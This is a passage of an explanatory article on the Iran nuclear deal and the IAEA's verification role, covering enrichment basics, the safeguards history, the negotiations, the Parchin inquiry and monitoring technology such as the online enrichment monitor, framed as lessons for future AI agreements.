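# The Iran nuclear deal and its reliance on the IAEA for verification, with lessons for agreements on AI

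## Nuclear inspections and Iran before the deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, was an agreement that Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties agreed to lift economic sanctions. The parties gave the job of checking those limits to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which was not a party to the deal but had already spent twelve years investigating Iran. *Iran and Nuclear Verification* (Findlay, 2024) calls the case the most complex and longest-running of its kind in the agency's history. States that wanted to limit advanced artificial intelligence by agreement would also have to decide who checks compliance, and Iran's case is one of the few long records they could study.

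### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the lighter form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle is slightly richer in U-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

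The percentages are a poor guide to how much work it takes to get from one level to the next. Suppose the plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of which are U-235, and discards only the heavier atoms.

| Share of U-235 | What the level means | Atoms left of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 |
| 3.67% | The ceiling Iran accepted in the deal, enough for power-reactor fuel | 191 |
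| 20% | The line between low and high enriched uranium | 35 |
| 60% | The highest level at which Iran later built up a stock | 12 |
| 90% | Weapons grade | 8 |

When the plant has enriched uranium to 3.67%, it has already removed about four fifths of the atoms it would have to remove to reach 90%. At 20%, it has removed about 97% of them. Real plants lose some U-235 in the waste, and the work required is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but most of the work is still done at low enrichment levels. Breakout time, the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so, therefore falls quickly as the state's stock becomes more enriched.

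The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses a planning figure called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can no longer be ruled out. For high enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of U-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 42 kg at 60%. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so a smaller mass could explode. The agency also estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three weeks to turn pure compounds of high enriched uranium into metal bomb parts, and three to twelve months if it started with low enriched uranium. Inspections every few months may therefore catch the diversion of reactor fuel in time, but would probably be too late to catch the diversion of uranium at 60%.

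Plutonium, which forms in reactors, is the other bomb material. Iran's plan for a heavy-water reactor at Arak raised concern that it could make plutonium for a bomb, though uranium enrichment remained the main dispute.

### What the IAEA may do

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its inspectors report their findings to the Director General, the head of its staff, who reports to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a country has broken its obligations. If it has, Article XII.C of the agency's Statute has the Board call on the country to correct the breach and report the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The agency itself has no power to punish anyone. But its Statute allows it to apply its checks to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement"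 if the parties ask, which left room for a job like verifying the 2015 Iran deal.

Most of the IAEA's work rests on safeguards agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970, and its safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974. Iran must declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, report changes, and let inspectors verify its declarations.

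Inspectors can check whether a country's nuclear declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists matches what they find, and whether it is complete, meaning that the country has left nothing out. The IAEA holds that a safeguards agreement covers both. Iran was still denying this in December 2014, according to *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015). For decades, the agency itself paid little attention to completeness. In practice, its inspectors went to the places that governments had named. In theory, they could demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but the agency mostly avoided this as too confrontational.

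This weakness became clear in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it at sites their routine visits had not covered. The IAEA responded with two new instruments, both of which are important throughout its dealings with Iran.

The first is a reporting rule called Modified Code 3.1, which the Board approved in 1992. The old rule required a state to submit the design of a new facility 180 days before nuclear material entered it, when the building might be nearly finished. Under the modified rule, the state must submit the design as soon as it decides to build.

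The second is the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it must tell the agency about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research that involves no nuclear material, and must let inspectors into places beyond its declared facilities. Each state decides whether to sign. Hibbs also points out that the Protocol sets no deadline for answering the agency's questions, gives inspectors no right to interview people, and does not mention work on the weapon itself.

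Two techniques support these legal rights. The first is environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with ultraclean cloth and send it to laboratories that can measure the make-up of single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Uranium dust is hard to remove completely, so samples from a wall or workbench can show what people handled in a room years earlier. Because the method is so sensitive, inspectors first swipe their own hands and clothes to rule out having carried the particles in.

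Continuity of knowledge is the agency's term for an unbroken record of where material and equipment are. Seals and cameras maintain the record while no inspector is present. If inspectors measured a cylinder in March and its seal is intact in June, they can rely on the March figure. If the record breaks, they have to measure again, and any material they cannot find goes unmeasured.

### From Natanz to the first non-compliance finding

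In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, said at a press conference that Iran was building secret nuclear sites. Some of the group's information proved accurate, and former US officials later indicated that the US government had known at least part of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Intelligence agencies, not inspectors, had found the enrichment plant at Natanz, and governments briefed the IAEA. The agency had never cited Iran for a breach in the country's 29 years under safeguards.

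Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked to see the sites that September and visited them the following February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), his report to the Board in June, describes a pilot plant at Natanz with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in place, and a commercial plant next to it meant for over 50,000. Iran was not due to start installing centrifuges in the commercial plant until 2005, so under the 180-day rule it was not yet required to tell the agency about the plant. Iran accepted Modified Code 3.1 within days of the visit.

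The clear breaches concerned uranium. Iran had imported 1,800 kg of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them, and it admitted this only after the supplier had confirmed the shipment to the IAEA. Iranian officials argued that the amount fell below a threshold in the safeguards agreement. The IAEA replied that the threshold applied only to announcing imports in advance, and that Iran still had to report the material.

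Iran also maintained that it had developed its centrifuges by simulation, without putting uranium into any machine. Inspectors had two reasons to doubt this. First, one of the imported gas cylinders was 1.9 kg lighter than declared, which Iran blamed on leaking valves. Second, Iran at first refused to let inspectors take swipe samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, arguing that only an Additional Protocol could oblige it to. When it relented, the inspectors found that someone had altered the premises, but the swipes still picked up particles of low and high enriched uranium that did not match any material Iran had declared. ElBaradei told the Board about the particles in a November report with the same title as the first, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran had conceded in October that the missing gas had gone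 into centrifuge tests at Kalaye. It also admitted to a laser enrichment programme and to having separated a little plutonium between 1988 and 1992. It attributed the enriched particles to contamination on imported parts, a claim the agency was still investigating.

To avoid being referred to the Security Council, Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, sign an Additional Protocol and follow it before ratifying it. Iran signed the protocol in December but never ratified it. For about two years, inspectors still had the wider access that the protocol allows, and between June and September 2004 they used it at six locations connected with enrichment, plutonium separation and other undisclosed work.

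It is unclear how much the Protocol itself achieved. Hibbs argues that the biggest revelations of 2003 and 2004 came from Iran's own declarations, and concludes that verification depends on the inspected state's cooperation, whatever the agency's legal powers. That seems right but incomplete. Iran made its most important admissions when the laboratory results had already been presented and it faced the threat of referral, so its candour was partly due to the inspectors and the governments behind them.

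The arrangement with the Europeans broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, a finding it would not make again until June 2025. In February 2006 it reported the case to the Security Council. The Board made both decisions without consensus. Iran objected that only inspectors could determine non-compliance, and that their reports had never used the word. It also argued that the breaches had been known since 2003 and that it had since corrected many of them. Other states rejected the first argument, but the second had some force because the Board had delayed its finding. Hibbs
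 argues that a prompt finding in 2003 would have made the agency look less political, but might have lost the inspectors the access through which they learned most of what they knew.

Two days after the referral Iran announced that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol. No treaty obliged it to continue.

### Sanctions and Fordow

The Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. The first made the Board's request for a halt to enrichment a legal obligation, and four of the later ones imposed sanctions. The Council also gave the IAEA work beyond the safeguards agreement. In 2010 it asked for a report on whether Iran was obeying the resolutions, and Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, sent the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) to both the Board and the Council on the same day. Iran kept enriching uranium, and that year it raised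 the enrichment level to 20%.

In March 2007 Iran also told the agency that it was withdrawing from Modified Code 3.1 and going back to the 180-day rule, although its safeguards agreement does not let one side change such arrangements alone. In September 2009 it disclosed that it was building a second enrichment site, Fordow, and argued that it had given enough notice under the old rule. The Board called Iran's failure to disclose the site earlier "inconsistent with" its obligations but made no new finding of non-compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's legal adviser had said earlier that year, in a dispute about reactor designs, that withholding them was inconsistent with Iran's obligations but hard to class as a breach of the safeguards agreement in itself.

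The IAEA had also collected information suggesting that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive until at least 2003, and its director general, Yukiya Amano, gave the Board of Governors a summary in November 2011. Iran disputed the authenticity of some of the evidence and said that answering the agency's questions would expose secrets about its missiles and conventional forces. The agency was in a weak position because it has less authority where no nuclear material is involved.

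By 2012 the IAEA was spending more than €12 million a year on verification in Iran, more than in any other country except Japan. Hibbs finds that since 2005 the agency had had little difficulty accounting for the material and activities Iran had declared. However, it could not determine whether Iran also had undeclared material or activities.

When serious negotiations began in 2013, the six powers faced a government that had hidden nuclear work for about twenty years and had since dropped both the Additional Protocol and Modified Code 3.1 when relations soured. Iran saw itself as the victim of a campaign by the big powers, and it had watched the agency's findings lead to sanctions. Neither side trusted the other much, but IAEA inspectors were already visiting Iranian plants under an agreement that would bind Iran whether or not the talks succeeded. The negotiators took that agreement as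 their starting point on verification, knowing it would not be enough. In 2005 the agency had told the Board that even the Additional Protocol fell short for a country with Iran's history, and that it needed access to individuals, procurement records and certain military-owned workshops. Iran had refused most of this for years, and the powers now had to find out what it would accept in exchange for an end to sanctions.

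## How states negotiated the deal and gave verification to the IAEA, 2013 to 2015

### The secret talks and the interim accord

Iran and the six powers had held formal talks since 2006 with little result. The deadlock broke in a secret channel between Iran and the United States, hosted by Oman. Two US officials, Puneet Talwar and Jake Sullivan, held preparatory meetings with Iranians in 2011 and 2012, according to Al-Monitor (2015). A book extract in ThePrint says their July 2012 meeting in Muscat failed because Iran insisted on its right to enrich uranium, while the Americans held that it could only import enriched fuel. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior team to Oman in March 2013.

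In a radio interview, *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran*, Burns (2015) recalled that both sides arrived sceptical. He said that sanctions had by then halved Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency, but that progress came only after Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June. Rouhani had campaigned on engagement with the West and apparently learned of the channel only after the vote. ABC News (2013) reported that the Americans brought technical experts to at least five meetings that year and did not start telling their allies about the talks until September.

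Inspection was one of the harder subjects to negotiate. Before the interim accord, inspectors went to the enrichment plants about once a week. The Americans wanted them there every day. They also wanted access to the supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, to make it harder for Iran to divert material or parts to a hidden plant. Burns called daily access "quite hard-fought" and saw it as a precedent for the final deal.

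On 24 November 2013 Iran and the six powers agreed the Joint Plan of Action, a renewable six-month interim accord. Iran would stop enriching above 5%, dilute or convert its stock of 20% uranium, and make no further advances at Natanz, Fordow and Arak. The powers suspended some sanctions and let Iran recover part of its oil revenue held abroad. The text, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C* reproduces, also provided for "a mutually defined enrichment programme" in any final settlement. The Americans had dropped their opposition to Iranian enrichment, which had sunk the Muscat meeting. Inspection became more important as a result, because someone had to check how much uranium Iran enriched and to what level.

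The parties gave that job to the IAEA, which had no part in the accord. They asked for its help in a joint letter on 13 January 2014, a week before the accord took effect, and the Board of Governors endorsed the request on 24 January, four days after it began. In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors*, Yukiya Amano said the agency would have to nearly double its staff for Iran. He put the extra cost at about €6 million for six months and could find only €500,000 in the existing budget. Seventeen countries offered money, but the agency was still €1.6 million short at a later meeting.

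The interim accord went well as a limited trial run. Hibbs and Persbo (2015) judged in *Verification in Iran* that Iran had "duly implemented its obligations" by August 2015. But the trial mostly covered places and material that Iran had declared. The Additional Protocol was still not in operation, and in June 2015 Amano told the Board that the agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The accord showed that inspectors could keep a daily count at Natanz, which few people had doubted. The powers learned much less about how Iran would react to a request to visit a place it had not declared.

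### What each side wanted from inspection

The final deal took another twenty months. Iran negotiated with the six powers, and the EU's foreign policy chief also took part. Two physicists led the technical talks: Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary. The six powers had somewhat different priorities and often had to negotiate among themselves first, according to *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks* (Hinderstein, 2025). The deal also needed practical help from some of them. Russia could take Iran's uranium enriched to 20%, and China helped plan the conversion of the Arak reactor.

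The Americans based their case on breakout time, which experts at US national laboratories calculated for each proposal. A long breakout time is of little use unless somebody notices that Iran has begun to break out, so Washington wanted inspectors to detect any violation early and conclusively. Western governments also wanted assurance that Iran had no hidden plants, which Hibbs and Persbo describe as a key objective.

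Iran wanted sanctions lifted and, after the deal ended, the same treatment as any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. On inspections, it mainly tried to avoid new permanent obligations. The interim accord said the final settlement would include ratification of the Additional Protocol. Iran negotiated this down to a promise to apply the Protocol provisionally and to seek ratification eight years later. Iranian sources told Hibbs and Persbo that delaying ratification would give Iran leverage over US lawmakers, who might otherwise refuse to lift the later rounds of sanctions.

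In April 2015, after talks in Lausanne, the EU and Iran read out a joint statement on the outlines of a deal. It was brief on verification: Iran would apply the Additional Protocol and Modified Code 3.1, and the IAEA would have modern technology and "enhanced access through agreed procedures". The White House and the Iranian foreign ministry then issued fact sheets that differed in content, and Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, accused the Americans of lying (Chalmers and Persbo, *Above and beyond*, 2015). Moniz said that month that he expected "anywhere, anytime" access. By July John Kerry, the secretary of state, was saying that arms control had no such standard and that the negotiators had never discussed it. Iraq had accepted something close to it, but only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

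The deal of 14 July set these main limits:

| | Iran's position in May 2015 | Limit under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Basic centrifuges installed at Natanz | 15,420 | 5,060 for ten years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 5% under the interim accord | 3.67% for fifteen years |
| Stock of low enriched uranium gas | 8,715 kg | 300 kg for fifteen years |
| Fordow | 2,710 centrifuges, idle since January 2014 | No enrichment for fifteen years |
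| Arak | Heavy-water reactor under construction | A redesigned reactor that would not make weapons-grade plutonium |

These limits were much tighter than the quantities that ordinary safeguards are designed to detect. About two thirds of the weight of uranium hexafluoride is uranium, so 300 kg of the gas at 3.67% contains roughly 7.4 kg of U-235. That is about a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low enriched uranium, 75 kg of U-235, which is the amount whose diversion routine inspections aim to detect. Chalmers and Persbo, writing for the London research group VERTIC, had warned in April that many governments would treat any uranium above the agreed level as a violation, even though every measurement has a margin of error, and that more sensitive instruments could also raise more false alarms.

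The IAEA therefore needed wider powers in Iran than its standard agreements gave it. Some member states and commentators favoured an "Additional Protocol Plus", a stronger version of the Protocol with access to more people, documents and places. Chalmers and Persbo advised against it because states had taken years to accept the existing Protocol, and a tougher version written for one country would look like the work of the nuclear-armed powers. They preferred a one-off arrangement under the clause of the agency's Statute that lets it verify agreements between states on request. The negotiators did this, and stated in the deal that it set no precedent for any other country.

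### How the request reached the inspectors

The parties could not give the IAEA orders, so they wrote only that the agency "will be requested to monitor and verify the voluntary nuclear-related measures" in the text of the deal (published by the United States Institute of Peace as *The Final Deal*, 2015). Three further steps gave the agency a working mandate.

The UN Security Council took the first on 20 July, when it unanimously adopted *Resolution 2231* (2015). The resolution endorsed the deal and asked the Director General to verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted. He was to report regularly to the Board and, as appropriate, to the Council, and to both at any time if he had reasonable grounds to believe there was a serious problem with Iran's compliance.

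The Board of Governors then had to approve the verification work. In his report to the Board, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2015), Amano asked for authority to do the work and to exchange information with the Joint Commission, which he described to the Board as "a mechanism of the countries concerned". The Board authorised both on 25 August, provided that funds were available and the work followed the agency's standard practices.

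The remaining step was to fund the work. Amano estimated the cost at €9.2 million a year, of which €3 million was for the Additional Protocol and €6.2 million for the deal's own measures. Until the end of 2016, all of it had to come from voluntary contributions. Chalmers and Persbo had warned that donors can withdraw this kind of funding, although it is flexible. The United States supplied about 67% of the agency's voluntary money and the European Commission another 14%, so parties to the deal were also likely to be the verifier's main funders.

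### Which duties would survive the deal

Inspectors would use several sets of powers on the same visits, but those powers had very different legal bases. The safeguards agreement was the most secure, since it would stay in force after the deal ended, as long as Iran remained in the NPT. Iran also agreed to apply Modified Code 3.1 for as long as the safeguards agreement was in force, but it had stopped applying that rule in 2007 and had faced few consequences for that step in particular.

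Iran's commitment to the Additional Protocol was less secure. Iran would apply it provisionally, and in 2023 its government would ask parliament to ratify it. Ratification would make the Protocol a permanent obligation, but if the deal ended first, Iran could tell the IAEA that it would stop applying it, as it had done in 2006. Hibbs and Persbo write that the powers "wagered" that trade and sanctions relief would lead Iran to ratify.

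The monitoring measures specific to the deal went furthest beyond normal inspections, but they were also the easiest for Iran to stop because they rested on political commitment alone. They included continuous surveillance of centrifuge parts for twenty years and monitoring of uranium ore concentrate for twenty-five. The parties called these measures "voluntary", and Resolution 2231 did not clearly make them legally binding. UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, and in the resolution the Council "decides", with explicit reference to its sanctions powers, how the old sanctions would end and how they could return. It used weaker verbs for the deal itself, which it endorsed, urged states to implement in full and requested the IAEA to verify.

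### Who held which job

The parties did not hand the IAEA the whole task of enforcement. They divided the work as follows.

| Function | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Setting the limits | Iran, the six powers and the EU |
| Collecting facts | IAEA inspectors |
| Confirming that Iran had taken the first steps, which released sanctions relief | The IAEA's Director General |
| Judging compliance with the deal | Each party for itself |
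| Judging compliance with the safeguards agreement | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
| Settling disputes | The Joint Commission, on which the IAEA had no seat |
| Punishing | The Security Council, through snapback, a way of restoring UN sanctions that no veto could stop; the United States and the EU, through their own sanctions |

Once the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had completed its initial steps, the earlier UN sanctions resolutions would end without a further vote. An adverse report had no such automatic effect. A state in the deal had to notify the UN Security Council that it believed there was significant non-performance. It could do so without a finding from the IAEA, and it could also choose not to act on an adverse report. This spared inspectors from ruling on political questions, but it left the consequences of their work to governments that might have other reasons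 to act or hold back.

Verification also applied to only one side. The IAEA inspected Iran, but no outside body checked whether the United States and the Europeans delivered the promised sanctions relief. If Iran thought that a remaining sanction was blocking this relief, it could consult the government concerned and then go to the Joint Commission, where the other parties held seven of the eight seats. This made some sense, because only Iran had accepted nuclear limits and governments publish their sanctions laws. But banks can still refuse to lend after a government repeals a sanction. When Iran complained about the results, it would have no neutral record to set beside the IAEA's reports on its own conduct.

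### The roadmap and Parchin

The negotiators dealt separately with the evidence, which Amano had summarised in 2011, that Iran had once worked on a nuclear explosive. Ten rounds of talks between the IAEA and Iran from January 2012 to May 2013 had produced nothing. In November 2013, two weeks before the interim accord, the two sides agreed on a step-by-step process that eventually contained eighteen measures. Iran carried out all fifteen that concerned its declared programme, but by July 2015 it had completed only one of the three that concerned possible weapons work.

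On the day of the deal, Amano and Salehi signed a "Road-map" with fixed dates. Iran would send written explanations by 15 August, the agency would reply with questions by 15 September, all activities under the roadmap would end by 15 October, and Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December. In the deal itself, before Iran had answered any questions under the roadmap, the six powers promised to follow the assessment with a Board resolution "with a view to closing the issue". Iran would not apply the Additional Protocol until after the inquiry had ended, so inspectors could not use the Protocol's access rights and had to rely on the safeguards agreement and whatever Iran chose to allow.

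The most contested site was Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Member states had given the IAEA information that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel-walled chamber there that could contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosives.

Such a chamber would suit tests of how a bomb's core behaves when explosives compress it. The agency first asked to see the building in February 2012. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area.

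The IAEA and Iran settled the terms of the visit in a confidential side arrangement. In August 2015 the Associated Press reported on a draft under which Iranian experts, not IAEA inspectors, would take the environmental samples. Critics in the US Congress were already complaining that they could not see the side arrangements. Amano (2015), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, replied that he had a legal duty to keep them confidential, as with hundreds of similar ones with other states. He added that this arrangement did not lower the agency's standards.

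In September he acknowledged that Iranians had taken the samples. The agency followed the work by video, still cameras and GPS tracking, according to Erdbrink and Sanger's *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (2015). Accounts differ on whether inspectors were present. Western diplomats had told Reuters that they would be, but Iran's atomic energy spokesman said that they had not been physically present, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* gives the same account. The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015) reported that Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, knew of no other case in which a country under such suspicion had collected its own samples.

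Cameras and tracking can confirm which wall a swipe sample came from, but they are less able to replace an inspector who walks around a room and decides where to look. Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building on 20 September, a few days after the Iranians had taken the samples. The two men found signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber.

Even so, the samples did not support Iran's claim that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories found no explosive compounds or ingredients consistent with long-term storage. They did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), published on 2 December, Amano reported that the evidence did not support Iran's account, and that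 Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

### The assessment and the closing of the file

The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It also concluded that some work had continued afterwards, including computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills. The agency had no credible indications that such work took place after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to the work.

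Iran denied ever having a coordinated weapons programme. It refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling, saying the work was for conventional weapons. The IAEA had received no new information since 2011 on three of the twelve areas it was investigating, including preparations for a nuclear test.

On 15 December the IAEA Board adopted by consensus the resolution *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015). The Board noted that Iran and the agency had carried out the roadmap's activities on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". It also decided that twelve earlier resolutions on Iran, including the one that found it in non-compliance in September 2005, would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal.

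Critics could fairly argue that the powers had pressed the IAEA to close a question it had not finished answering. They had set the deadline and promised the outcome in advance, and the Board credited Iran with completing a list of activities, regardless of the quality of its answers. In August, Hibbs and Persbo had warned that the agency would lose credibility if it appeared to relent, but that Iran might walk away if it reported frankly. Amano published findings that contradicted Iran's denials, and Iran still went ahead with the deal. The pressure is evident in the timetable and the Board's decision, but much less so in the agency's report. The Board also affirmed that the deal did not alter the agency's right to verify Iran's safeguards obligations, so inspectors could still pursue new evidence.

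The Obama administration reportedly believed that Iran was unlikely to admit to a weapons programme and that verifying its future commitments did not require an admission. Kerry welcomed the Board's vote because it let the Board turn to verifying the deal. Some evidence supports this position. The IAEA had spent years asking for access to Parchin and got it within ten weeks of the deal, when Iran had sanctions relief to gain. If the powers had held out for a confession, they might have got neither the confession nor daily inspections at Natanz.

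*JCPOA and the IAEA* (Rajiv, 2015) raises the best objection, which is that the IAEA cannot vouch that a country's declarations are complete unless it understands the whole of the country's past programme. Inspectors could count centrifuges at Natanz without knowing what Iranian engineers had done in 2002. But to search for hidden work, they needed to know which people, workshops and equipment had been involved in the earlier work, and they could establish only that the Parchin chamber was no longer in the building. The deal gave Iran little reason to tell them more. It offered earlier relief from some remaining sanctions if the agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but that relief was due after eight years anyway. The powers probably made the right trade for monitoring known plants, though it somewhat weakened the search for hidden ones.

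## The monitoring equipment and what it measured

A hidden enrichment plant would still have needed uranium and centrifuges. The negotiators therefore had the IAEA track both from where Iran produced them, and set a separate duration for each measure. The UN Security Council published the details in an annex to Resolution 2231. Most of the measures' durations were counted from January 2016, when the deal's nuclear limits took effect.

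| What inspectors could watch | Intended duration | Cheating it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Sending uranium to a secret conversion plant |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows, and the machines that make them | 20 years | Building extra centrifuges |
| Centrifuges and piping in storage | 15 years | Reinstalling machines or moving them to another site |
| The halls at Natanz, every day if the agency asked | 15 years | Adding centrifuges or changing the pipes between them |
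| Enrichment levels and seals, by electronic devices | 15 years or longer | Enriching above 3.67%, or opening sealed equipment between visits |

### From the mine to the centrifuge hall

Uranium ore concentrate is the powder that a mill extracts from mined rock. Iran agreed that inspectors could check how much concentrate it produced or imported, and confirm that all of it went to the conversion plant at Esfahan, which turns it into gas. These checks go further than even the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016). A secret plant that started from natural uranium would need about eight tonnes for one bomb. A few lorries could carry that much without attracting attention, but inspectors with reliable figures for the mines and mills would find that eight tonnes had not reached Esfahan.

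The rotor is the tube that spins inside a centrifuge. Some models join several short tubes with bellows, thin flexible sections that allow a long rotor to spin faster. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows it had, including those already inside centrifuges, and inspectors could count and number them. Iran also had to declare the equipment that makes these parts, such as flow-forming machines for metal tubes and filament-winding machines for carbon fibre. Inspectors would then use cameras and seals to check whether Iran was making more rotors than its permitted programme needed.

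How many missing rotors would matter depends on the centrifuge model. To make one bomb's worth of uranium a year from natural uranium, a secret plant would need about 5,000 to 6,000 of Iran's first-generation machines, the IR-1. The Washington Institute estimates that the newer IR-2m does three to five times as much work as an IR-1, so 950 to 1,600 of those would be enough. The deal was therefore stricter about newer models. From the end of year 8, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but until year 10 it had to build them without rotors.

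Iran also had thousands of centrifuges that it was no longer allowed to run. It moved about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms into storage at Natanz, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. It stored the cascades' pipework, valves and electrical equipment in the same hall, under continuous monitoring. Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace one that had failed. It could have abused this rule by reporting working machines as broken and keeping them along with their replacements, so the IAEA had to confirm each failure before Iran removed the machine.

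A typical electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre around a door or container and records the time if anyone opens the loop. It cannot record what the person took out, so inspectors also need a camera. Under the deal, electronic seals could report their status to inspectors elsewhere on the same site. By June 2016 the IAEA was receiving 25% more images and other data each day from its surveillance systems in Iran than before the deal took effect, and almost twice as much as before 2014.

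These checks are more useful together than separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have an independent 50% chance of noticing each of three things: diverted uranium, extra rotors and piping taken from storage. A government that needs all three has only a 12.5% chance of escaping notice. To avoid the checks, it would have to build a second supply chain, with its own mine or imports, conversion plant and centrifuge workshop. Each would need staff and suppliers, and would give intelligence agencies another chance to discover the supply chain.

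The independence is questionable, though, because the same government controls access at every stage. All these counts also started from an inventory that Iran supplied. Inspectors could record every rotor Iran showed them, but one hidden before 2016 would never have entered the record. A later gap in the record causes a similar problem. After Iran ended the monitoring of centrifuge production in early 2021, Iran Watch calculated that if Iran had made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites by May 2025, it would have over 1,300 unused advanced machines, about enough for the secret plant described above.

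### How the online enrichment monitor works

At Natanz, inspectors had to verify that the gas leaving the centrifuges contained no more than 3.67% U-235. They had previously sent samples to the agency's laboratories in Austria, and results took three weeks or longer. In January 2016 the IAEA installed a device that measured enrichment continuously, the first time it had used this model at any plant. According to *OLEM* (2016), an account by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), US national laboratories originally developed the device to monitor an agreement under which Russia diluted highly enriched uranium.

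The monitor sits around a header pipe, which collects gas from many cascades. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) explains that inspectors can install the monitor outside the cascade halls, which makes maintenance easier. The monitor needs no radioactive source of its own because it uses radiation that the uranium emits.

When an atom of U-235 decays, it often emits a gamma ray with an energy of 186 thousand electronvolts (keV). A sodium iodide crystal beside the pipe counts these rays. The count rises with the amount of U-235 in the pipe, but it does not give the enrichment level by itself, because a pipe full of slightly enriched gas can emit as many rays as a nearly empty pipe of highly enriched gas. The device therefore also measures pressure and temperature to calculate the gas's density. Dividing the gamma count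 by the density gives a figure proportional to the share of U-235.

March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, write the relationship as

enrichment = K × (R − B) / density

where R is the number of counts per second, B is the background from anything other than the gas, and K is a constant that depends on the pipe and the counting method. They tested the device at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in August 2014 on gas at five enrichment levels, from natural uranium to 93.7%. They calculated K from the data at 4.62%, where they had the most measurements, and then checked it against the other levels.

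The following readings are invented, apart from K, which is rounded from one of the Oak Ridge results.

| Quantity | Invented reading |
|---|---|
| Pressure and temperature | 40 torr (about a twentieth of normal air pressure) and 27°C |
| Density of the gas | 0.75 kg per cubic metre |
| Total count, R | 15 per second |
| Background, B | 6 per second |
| K | 0.3 |

The enrichment level is 0.3 × (15 − 6) / 0.75 = 3.6%, just below the limit. If the operator doubles the pressure, the count from the gas rises from 9 to 18 and the density rises to 1.5, so the result is still 3.6%. If the gas count doubles while the density stays the same, enrichment has risen to 7.2% and Iran has broken the limit.

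The Oak Ridge team estimated the uncertainty in K at 1.3% to 2.6%, depending on the counting method. At the deal's ceiling, a 2% error is less than 0.1 percentage points. The monitor could therefore easily detect enrichment to 5% or 20%, but it could not by itself establish whether Iran had reached 3.70%. The IAEA kept taking some samples because laboratory results are more precise.

### Deposits, gauges and other pipes

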